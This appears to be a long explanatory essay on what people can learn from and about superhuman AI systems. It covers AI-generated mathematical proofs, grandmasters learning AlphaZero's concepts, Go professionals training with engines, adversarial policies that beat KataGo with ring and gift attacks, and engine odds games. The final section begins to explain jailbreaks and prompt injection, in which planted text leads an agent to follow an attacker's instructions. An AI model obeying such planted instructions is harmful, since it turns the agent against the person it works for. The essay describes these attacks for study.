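In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether they can break down. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense*, reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The agents found a case in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

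The proof is correct, but mathematicians have learned little from it so far. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Both spoke within weeks of the announcement. Mathematicians have often needed years to understand a hard human-written proof, so it is too early to group this one with the 243-move chess win.

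Maynard had also signed a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics. Tao (2026) published it in a blog post, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies now produce solutions too quickly for anyone to do this work.

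Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding change. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, which humans proved over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take many people to interpret an AI system's proofs, and that this is not necessarily a defect.

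Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can rely on a result that no individual fully grasps, but each part of that argument had an author who could answer questions about it. In a talk reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao advised mathematicians to describe how they reached a result, including what they tried that didn't work. A finished proof usually leaves this out, as a tablebase leaves out the reasons for a move.

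Some AI arguments have been much easier to absorb. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) settled a question that had been open for decades. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. The paper gives a method that always finds it in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links, without making any random choices. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

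People cannot simplify an argument without understanding much of it, so this is evidence that the three specialists could follow the model's ideas. It is weaker evidence that they could come up with a similar idea for the next problem, as Michie's standard would require. They also had an easier subject than the mathematicians who are reading the Navier-Stokes proof, because an algorithm is a series of steps, each with a definite effect on the network, and specialists had been studying the available steps for decades.

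People can also produce correct results they don't fully understand. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for finding minimum spanning trees and proved that no other method based on comparing prices could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they could not say how fast their method was.

### What an explanation costs

The strategies that people managed to explain had aims they could name, such as reaching a corner or breaking a defence. Experts could not explain stretches of play that lacked such aims, such as the middle of the two-bishop ending, however long they studied. Browne needed only a few weeks of study to win with the queen. Nunn's advice took three books, and each reader must still spend time learning it. No one has yet produced a usable account of the 243-move win, though few have tried.

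Machines can produce correct results much faster than this. Suppose a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's manuscripts well enough to explain it to others. All 722 would take

722 × 2 = 1,444 weeks

or nearly 28 years for one person. A hundred specialists could finish in less than four months, if the papers happened to match their fields. OpenAI published them all on one day.

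## How did players learn from engines, and how long did it take?

Go professionals began to play measurably better openings about a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, once they could run a strong engine themselves. In chess, a small experiment suggests that top grandmasters can pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas much faster, from a few worked examples. It is harder to tell how much the players understood and how much they memorized.

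### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four current or former world champions. Earlier probes of AlphaZero could find only concepts that people had already defined, but this team started from AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play.

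The team defined a concept as a list of weights, one for each of the numbers that a layer of AlphaZero's network produces for a position. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They looked for a concept whose score was higher along the preferred line at every step:

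v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at the same step of the preferred line and the worse one. If AlphaZero avoided something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights meet these conditions, so the team chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team used two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the early version on some of those positions and tested it on others. With the concepts they report on, it improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

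The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, the two filters would leave

1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 17

The novelty filter depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so it cannot rule out that a grandmaster had already thought of a concept. The teachability filter kept only concepts that a learner can pick up from examples, which made success in the human trial more likely. The trial therefore provides little information about AlphaZero's other concepts.

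In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the extra bishop move is not the waste of time it seems. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Chess players know the idea of provoking a weakness, but the grandmaster had not thought of using it here.

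### Thirteen right answers, then twenty-four

Each grandmaster began with four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's answers to the same puzzles, with the continuations it predicted, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

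| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The group's share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but the error looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, with eight rising, three staying the same and two falling, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, rather than the seven times calculated from the published figures.

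A bigger problem is that the trial had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles, and started looking for stranger ones. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this strong already look for unusual ideas. They could have tested for this by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles and then giving everyone the same final round. They made a similar comparison with the student network, but not with people.

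The trial comes close to Donald Michie's ultra-strong standard because it tested people on new positions, but it lacked the comparison group that the standard requires. At best, the grandmasters learned part of each idea. On the concept behind the bishop puzzle, the player went from zero to two correct answers out of four.

### Where human concepts fade

Because the researchers taught by example, they didn't have to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. They tried to describe some of them, but warned that their descriptions might miss much of the meaning. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer one possible reason why such descriptions are hard to write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and a knight on a secure advanced square, in the largest of the networks that Ruoss and colleagues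 had trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

In the early layers, their best method was about 80 to 85 percent accurate at detecting whether a position illustrated one of these concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually dropped to between 50 and 65 percent, not far above chance if half of the test positions contain the concept. The researchers conclude that the network's computations become increasingly alien in the layers closer to its output.

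That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The last layers select a move, and once the network has used the knight's position to compare moves, it may no longer need a separate record of that position. A concept could therefore fade from the later layers even if it had influenced the decision in a way a chess teacher would recognise. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although one measure of material became harder to recover from its later layers. The two studies suggest that human concepts describe what a network detects in a position better than they describe how it chooses a move.

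Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Detectors trained on ordinary chess became less accurate, falling from 84 to 72 percent for knights on secure squares, for example. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns rather than grasped general principles. Part of the drop may come from the detectors, which had never seen such positions either. Changing the starting position is still a good way to separate memory from understanding, and researchers could use it with human players too.

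### Seventy years of Go moves

Go offers better evidence on how a whole profession learned. In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose a move of its own, and scored the player's decision by

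quality = 100 - (winning chance after KataGo's move - winning chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 percent, the player scores 97.

Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The analysis compared players with themselves over time, so the arrival of stronger newcomers cannot explain the rise. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. That sounds tiny, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the total is

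30 × 0.6 = 18 percentage points

By KataGo's estimates, a professional who improved this much would finish the opening well ahead of an opponent who had not.

The researchers also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their database. Until 2016, these novel moves came later and later, as expected with a growing database, but then players began to make them sooner. Professionals also became much better at choosing which novel moves to try. These had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, but after 2016 they were only about 0.09 points worse. Their quality rose by about 1.1 points, nearly twice the improvement in other moves.

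One weakness of this study is that it used an engine, KataGo, to score the moves. If several engines share a preference, a player who copies it will score higher even when the human alternative was just as good. This probably accounts for only part of the rise, because KataGo is so much stronger than any professional. However, Go has no independent record of correct moves like the one chess has for endings with a few pieces.

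### Watching an engine and using one

The improvement did not begin when professionals saw AlphaGo play. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. It measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the choice of Leela Zero, a free Go engine. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points.

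AlphaGo finished its match with Lee on March 15, 2016, and Leela Zero came out on October 25, 2017. In the 19 months between, professionals could study and discuss AlphaGo's published games, but the average loss barely fell. It dropped clearly after Leela Zero's release.

South Korea's military service allowed a further comparison, between players with and without access to engines. Male citizens serve for 18 to 24 months, and most players in the military had neither the time nor the computer to study with an engine. Their play showed no significant improvement in any month but one, while players with access improved steadily after Leela Zero appeared. But players in the military could enter at most one tournament a month, so they had less practice, and with fewer games to measure, any real improvement was harder to detect.

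Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned once they could see the engine's reasoning as well as its moves. Leela Zero shows candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the continuation it predicts. This is reasoning only in a loose sense, because it doesn't include reasons for the moves. But a player can enter a move that AlphaGo never played and see at once how the engine would punish it, which the commentators on move 37 couldn't do.

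Leela Zero also gave players far more examples. AlphaGo left only a limited set of published games, whereas a professional with an engine can generate new games every day and check every past loss. The study cannot separate the benefit of seeing the engine's analysis from the benefit of the extra practice. Either explanation would mean people learn much more from a system they can query than from a record of what it did.

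Even the starting date is uncertain. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts from February 2017, when the first public version of Leela, an older program, appeared. If that is right, professionals had some access to an engine eight months before Leela Zero, but there was little measurable gain in those months, perhaps because Leela was weaker or because players needed time to learn how to use it.

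The improvement was also limited to the opening and the early fighting. By March 2020, four years after Lee's defeat, Korean professionals had improved over roughly their first 50 moves of a game, but their 51st to 140th moves were no better than before. Positions at that stage are more complicated and differ more from game to game, so a lesson from one is harder to reuse in another.

### How long it took in other games

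Backgammon players took only about three years to abandon slotting after Bill Robertie published his computer analysis. The change involved a single choice on a few opening rolls, and anyone who accepted the analysis could make it in their next game.

Chess changed more slowly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) summarises research that found a noticeable jump in human chess skill after Deep Blue's victories, especially among younger players in the early 2000s. IBM never released Deep Blue, so these players must have learned from the engines they could buy for home computers. The delay in Go was similar, in that AlphaGo drew attention to what machines could do but players learned from other programs.

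The same research found no clear jump after AlphaZero. By then, chess players had been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade, and AlphaZero had less to add than AlphaGo did in Go. It may still have changed some players' styles. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play, but his account doesn't show how widely it influenced others.

The evidence from poker is weaker, because players discard most hands without showing them, so outsiders usually can't score their decisions. Professionals now train with programs called solvers. The user enters the possible hands and bet sizes, and the solver computes a strategy that is hard to exploit. Players then have to both learn the strategy and carry it out. If it involves bluffing with a certain hand 30 percent of the time, they have to do so without falling into a pattern, which Darren Elias thought most people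 could not manage.

### New patterns and less variety

As Go professionals improved, their openings became more alike. Choi and colleagues studied about 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. Players had refined these sequences over centuries to give both sides a fair result.

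Many of the favourite patterns disappeared soon after engines became available. The pattern that became most popular had almost never occurred before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7 percent. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed between 8 and 13 percent for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent.

The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

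HHI = Σ s²

Here s is each pattern's share. If n patterns were equally common, the index would be 1/n, so its rise from about 0.005 to 0.05 means that variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8 percent of those used by the strongest tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those used by the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that engines don't explain their moves, so it takes a very strong player to work out what to do next. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because top players prepare more thoroughly, or play one another so often that they have to know the same sequences.

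Beheim found a much smaller effect in more than 118,000 games from 1600 to 2024. The year-to-year change in the mix of opening moves peaked in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The main families of openings stayed the same, and their variety had already reached its lowest point in 2012.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves, which usually claim two corners. Engines choose mostly the same moves as people there, and what is new in their play comes afterwards, in how they continue in a corner. His yearly measure would also return to normal once everyone had adopted the new moves, because each year's play would again resemble the previous year's.

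Beheim links the earlier loss of variety in openings to changes in how players were grouped. Openings were most varied when professionals belonged to many small groups, and became more uniform as the internet and international tournaments joined these into a few large ones. Openings were therefore already becoming more uniform when engines arrived.

If a planner and a red team have trained with the same engine, they will tend to find the same moves and miss whatever the engine misses. This convergence is a problem for red teams even when the shared ideas are good.

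### Memorised moves or better judgement?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players were memorising engine moves without understanding them, which could in principle explain all of these changes. They removed the roughly 40 percent of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

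The researchers also checked whether players were only copying new moves from engines. They added 600,000 engine moves to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that any copied sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but players may have memorised in other ways. A position can be new as a whole but contain a corner pattern the player has studied for weeks. Choi's eight-move patterns are of this kind, and they can appear after move 20. A player may also have memorised another engine's top choice or KataGo's second choice, and the first test would not remove either. Anyone who prepares a sequence with an engine will also look up the opponent's likely departures from it.

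Players' use of time also suggests that they were memorising. Choi and colleagues found that after 2017, professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, for which they could not prepare. Players who no longer need to think about a sequence are probably remembering it. They may have understood it very well at home, but we can't tell that from the game.

Evidence from the later stages of games suggests that professionals also learned something more general. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board. To measure it, they treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network, then placed a stone at random and had KataGo estimate again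 who would end up owning each part of the board. Two points had a strong link if such stones tended to change the forecast for both. The researchers combined all the links into one number for strategic tension.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Better play alone would not explain the increase, because higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked ones. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters, whereas modern professionals create it by leaving several distant areas unsettled at once, as engines do. The measure covers the first 200 moves, so it reflects much more than memorised openings.

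Engines probably did not cause the whole change, because tension began to rise eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals and professionals had little to learn from them. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human errors become more frequent as fights build up in the later middle game, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. This fits the Korean results, in which professionals improved in the opening but not later. They had learned to enter the kinds of position that engines choose, but could not yet handle them as engines do.

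A direct test would give professionals positions that nobody could have studied in advance, for example by starting games from unusual arrangements of stones. If players who had trained with engines chose better moves in these positions than equally strong players who had not, memory could not explain the difference. However, professionals who have not trained with engines would now be hard to find.

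### Passing a discovery on

Most people learn a new strategy from other people, who may leave out the parts they don't understand. A strong player's reputation can also outweigh a move's results. Beheim describes an opening move that grew more popular among professionals in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable winning record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play.

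Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested in 2022 whether a machine's solutions would persist as people passed them on. Participants solved a planning problem in chains, each learning from the one before, and in some chains an algorithm took one participant's place. The people immediately after the algorithm did better, but the improvement soon disappeared further along the chain. The researchers suggest that people reverted to the kinds of solution they found natural.

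In a second experiment, published in 2025, Brinkmann and another group of colleagues found that people could preserve a machine's strategy under three conditions: it has to be hard for people to discover unaided, people have to be able to learn it, and it has to bring a clear advantage. AlphaGo's early corner invasion probably meets all three. Most of the moves in the 243-move chess win do not meet the second condition.

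Go professionals can each go back to an engine and check, so they don't depend on an unbroken chain of teachers. If a player forgets why a sequence works, or a famous colleague dismisses it, a few minutes of analysis can correct the mistake. Participants in Brinkmann's chains could learn only from the previous person's solution.

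## Can weaker players find the weaknesses of a stronger system?

A Go program that loses to novices can beat a superhuman engine almost every time, and people can learn to copy its strategy. The program is an adversarial policy, a strategy trained only to beat one system, often by exploiting a blind spot. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it to beat KataGo, the strongest Go engine then available to the public (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

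### Training a program to beat KataGo

The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but did not use the values inside it. They trained their attacker much as KataGo itself had learned, with three changes:

1. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
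3. It began against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

The first attacker won by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo used give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, predicted a win by about 135 points and passed. The attacker passed too and won by about 86. Human players agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, so this win is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays.

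The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. The researchers repeated the training against this version and got a second attacker that used a completely different method. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one AI chip, about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Programmers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the second attacker beat it in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

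The attacker itself plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Elo ratings cannot describe such a player. Winning 97.3 percent of games implies a rating

400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027) ≈ 623

points above KataGo's, so the novice who beat the attacker would have to be rated higher still.

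### A ring of stones

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker tricks KataGo into building a large group that forms a closed ring, and then captures the whole group.

In one game the team analysed, the attacker opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started a small group that any strong player would have considered dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the attacker slowly encircled the stones KataGo had used to surround the group. KataGo could have saved them with a simple move at any time until move 189, and someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. In games like this, KataGo's estimate often stays above 99 percent until one move before the capture.

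The researchers also took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, in ways that affected neither the best move nor which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Large rings are rare in normal games, so they seldom appeared in the games KataGo played against itself.

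### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server, and also won after giving it nine free moves at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost always beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against several more top programs.

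KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to study, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. One likely reason is that people mostly used KataGo to analyse sensible games, while the attack requires a player to make poor moves for a hundred turns, until the game looks lost. A program rewarded only for beating KataGo can learn to play this way because it isn't penalised for falling behind during the game.

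People therefore failed to foresee the flaw but could explain it once a machine had found it. Pelrine's explanation meets the strict standard because it worked in new positions and against programs that the attacker had never trained on. Partway through its training, the attacker was already beating an old version of KataGo that played without search, but the team's expert could find no consistent strategy in those games. A machine search may find weaknesses that people can confirm but cannot learn to exploit.

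### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the engine's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go engine around a vision transformer, a kind of network that combines information from distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's does. After each repair, they trained new attackers:

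| Repair | Attack | Visits by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
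| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could immediately take one back. But the attacker has arranged the board so that taking it back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule makes illegal.

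The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo also lost very few games to the attackers it had already played. Training KataGo to resist the known attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing used to find them. But each new attacker needed only a fraction of the computing that had gone into the defence, less than 5 percent in one case.

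The different rings look much alike to a human, and someone who understands one can defend against the rest just as easily, but KataGo seems to have learned each shape separately. The new network's result is also evidence against a theory that the type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a system that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to exploit a mistake they all share. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may resist better.

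### Weaknesses that people found by themselves

Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo once, in the fourth game of their 2016 match. He was behind when he played move 78, wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. According to Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent after the move, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Later analysis found that the move would have failed against a correct reply, so Lee won because AlphaGo misjudged the position.

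Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo seemed weaker when playing Black and after unexpected moves. He asked to play Black himself in the last game, which he considered the harder test, and lost. Some months later, the version called Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals. Lee had found a position that AlphaGo misjudged, but nobody turned it into a repeatable method like Pelrine's.

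In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no chess program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the deciding match in 1978 by 3.5-1.5, mostly by keeping the game quiet and waiting for the program to weaken its own position. The program beat him in the one game where he chose a sharp gambit. By 1989 his approach no longer worked, and Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat him 4-0.

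Blocked positions remained useful against engines for longer. In an online game in 2008, Hikaru Nakamura locked the pawns against Rybka, then the strongest engine, and shuffled his pieces. Rybka evaluated its position as better than his. It therefore gave up material to avoid a draw when the fifty-move rule was about to apply, and Nakamura eventually won.

Engines can still misjudge a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has less material but the opponent cannot break through. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White's extra rooks have no way in. Black does not have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search comes close to the fifty-move limit. According to the post, Leela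 does no better.

Stockfish's developers know about fortresses, but such positions are rare. A commenter on the post explains that, despite some recent progress, code to detect them has not improved the engine's results in test games enough to justify the extra complexity. So a known weakness can remain because other engines don't exploit it. This one is also of limited use to a human opponent, who must first survive long enough to build the fortress.

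### How large a head start do people need?

People who can't find a flaw in a stronger system may still beat it if they start with a large enough advantage. In chess odds games, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds of a knight or more. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* that the best earlier result against grandmasters in official knight-odds matches at one time limit was three wins, eight draws and ten losses by the engine Komodo Dragon.

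An ordinary chess engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts without a queen, it rates every move as losing and has little reason to prefer one that a human would find hard to answer. It has also encountered few such positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when the team removed a bishop, the ordinary network seemed to play as if the bishop were still there.

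The Leela team therefore trained networks specifically for odds games. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these networks trained against Maia, which imitates human players. More search improves their play only up to about 800 positions per move when they start without a queen, and about 20,000 when they start without a knight. Beyond that, *Search-contempt* explains, their play starts to resemble an ordinary engine's. A deeper search finds the correct reply to a trap, so the engine stops setting the trap even though a human would probably miss that reply.

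Two matches show roughly how much the special training helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes fast knight-odds matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara scored 7 points out of 10 against the ordinary network in March 2024. Awonder Liang scored 4.5 out of 14 against the specialised one that December. The difference is about 280 rating points by the Elo formula, though the samples are small.

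Joel Benjamin, who had worked on Deep Blue, then played eight slow games against Leela at knight odds. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes Leela's odds versions, whom Blass quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman adds that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point in nine blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports two blitz matches between Leela and Nakamura.

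The best slow games at larger handicaps come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), in which 17 players faced Leela, which started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Human side | Speed | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
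| Knight | Benjamin, rated 2473 | Slow | 4.5 of 8 |
| Knight | Caruana, world number two | Blitz | 0.5 of 9 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 2 of 16 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 4.5 of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players, rated 1900 to 2463 | Slow | 9 of 31 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, blitz rating over 2700 | Blitz | 20 of 34 |

Thinking time was worth more than the difference between a knight and a rook. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against members of the world's top 50, but only at 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an even match needs a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. If he is right, the Elo formula gives Magnus Carlsen, at 2804, an expected score of

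1/(1 + 10^((2600 - 2804)/400)) ≈ 0.76

per slow game at knight odds. Without a handicap, his rating implies about one point in 131 games against Stockfish. The engines and conditions differ, but a single knight and an hour or more to think seem to turn a hopeless contest into one that the best humans should win. Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, likewise expects top players to win slow games at knight odds, and thinks they would improve further in a rematch.

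Even so, players need great care to keep the advantage. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, measured by Stockfish on Lichess, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something. In the queen-for-knight contest, it often chose blocked positions, which humans had long used to defend against machines, because people could not see how to make progress without giving material back. Winning took more than 70 moves on average.

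Practice helped Xiong, who had a losing record on his first day and credited his eventual win partly to many earlier games against Leela without its queen. No other grandmaster who tried at that time limit came close to an even score.

Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while those who lose keep playing, and that Leela's quick replies encourage people to rush. The Jerusalem games are a stricter test, with supervised players and prize money for wins and draws. But 12 of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23, so their official ratings may have understated their strength.

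### Beating a system without predicting it

To carry out the ring attack, Pelrine had to predict only that KataGo would neglect a certain kind of danger. Knowing this helps greatly in beating KataGo, but it does not help predict where KataGo will invade or which groups it will sacrifice in an ordinary game. Finding one weakness also did not let the researchers foresee the next. After they blocked the passing trick, they had to train another attacker to discover the ring attack.

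Players can predict a stronger system's strategy and still lose to it. In odds games, the chess engine Leela starts with less material, and its opponents know that it will generally avoid exchanges and make the position hard to play. They also know the remedy, since chess teachers tell players who are ahead in material to trade pieces. Most still lose in blitz because they can't find the right moves quickly enough.

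The search for KataGo's weaknesses also depended on access to a copy of KataGo that never changed. The attacker could play as many games as it needed against that copy and lose without consequence. Researchers run similar searches for prompts that break language models, but an attack that works on one version may not work on the next. The attacker needed more training before the ring attack worked against later versions of KataGo.

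## How do human red teams do against AI models, and against AI red teams?

AI red teams now break the safeguards of language models much faster than people do, and in the largest recent comparisons they also break more of them. People still find some flaws that AI red teams miss.

Most of these tests use one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, and the agent follows them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal.

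### Success falls as the target gets stronger

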